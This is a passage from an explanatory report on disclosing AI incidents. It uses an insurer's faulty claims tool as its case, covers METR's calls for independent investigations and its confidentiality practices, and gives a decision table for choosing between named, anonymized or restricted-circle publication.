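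According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The insurer's reviewer could likewise confirm the misread code within days and leave the question of why nobody reviewed the denials for a second report.

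A reviewer could also leak the name. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The insurer can reduce the risk of a leak by letting the reviewer read the logs at the insurer's offices instead of sending copies.

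Before the review begins, the insurer and the reviewer should agree in writing on what the insurer may remove. A reasonable rule would let the insurer remove identifying details but not conclusions, and require the reviewer to disclose that details were removed. The insurer should also give up any right to withdraw silently, because otherwise the public would see only the reviews that companies were willing to finish.

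### A decision table

The publisher should start at the top of the table and use the first row that fits. "Many" means no company has more than a 10% chance of being the right one, the same limit suggested earlier for testing a draft. "Public traces" are outside records that a reader could link to the incident. The value of detail is how much other deployers would lose if the publisher removed the specifics.

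| Candidates | Public traces | Value of detail | Consent to naming | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Any | Any | Yes, from everyone the report would expose | Named report |
| Many | None found | Any | No | Anonymized public story, lightly edited |
| Many | Some | High | No | Heavily edited public story, with the specifics for a restricted circle |
| Many | Some | Low | No | Heavily edited public story |
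| Few | Any | High | No | Detailed report for a restricted circle, and a public warning about the fault that does not mention the incident |
| Few | Any | Low | No | Public totals, as a band if the numbers are small |

None of these routes replaces privately notifying the people harmed. An independent reviewer can be useful with any route, especially when readers have reason to distrust the publisher, as they might if the insurer wrote the report about itself.

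The right row for the insurer depends on who it fears will identify it. Without the region and the model's name, a stranger would have about a dozen candidates. If none of them stands out and nobody has published a matching record, the publisher can release the light edit publicly after removing the model's name. But rivals who hear from claims-software suppliers would have few candidates. If the insurer mainly fears losing clients to them, the publisher should send the tool's versions and codes to a restricted circle under TLP:AMBER+STRICT and have the tool's supplier warn its other customers about the new code.
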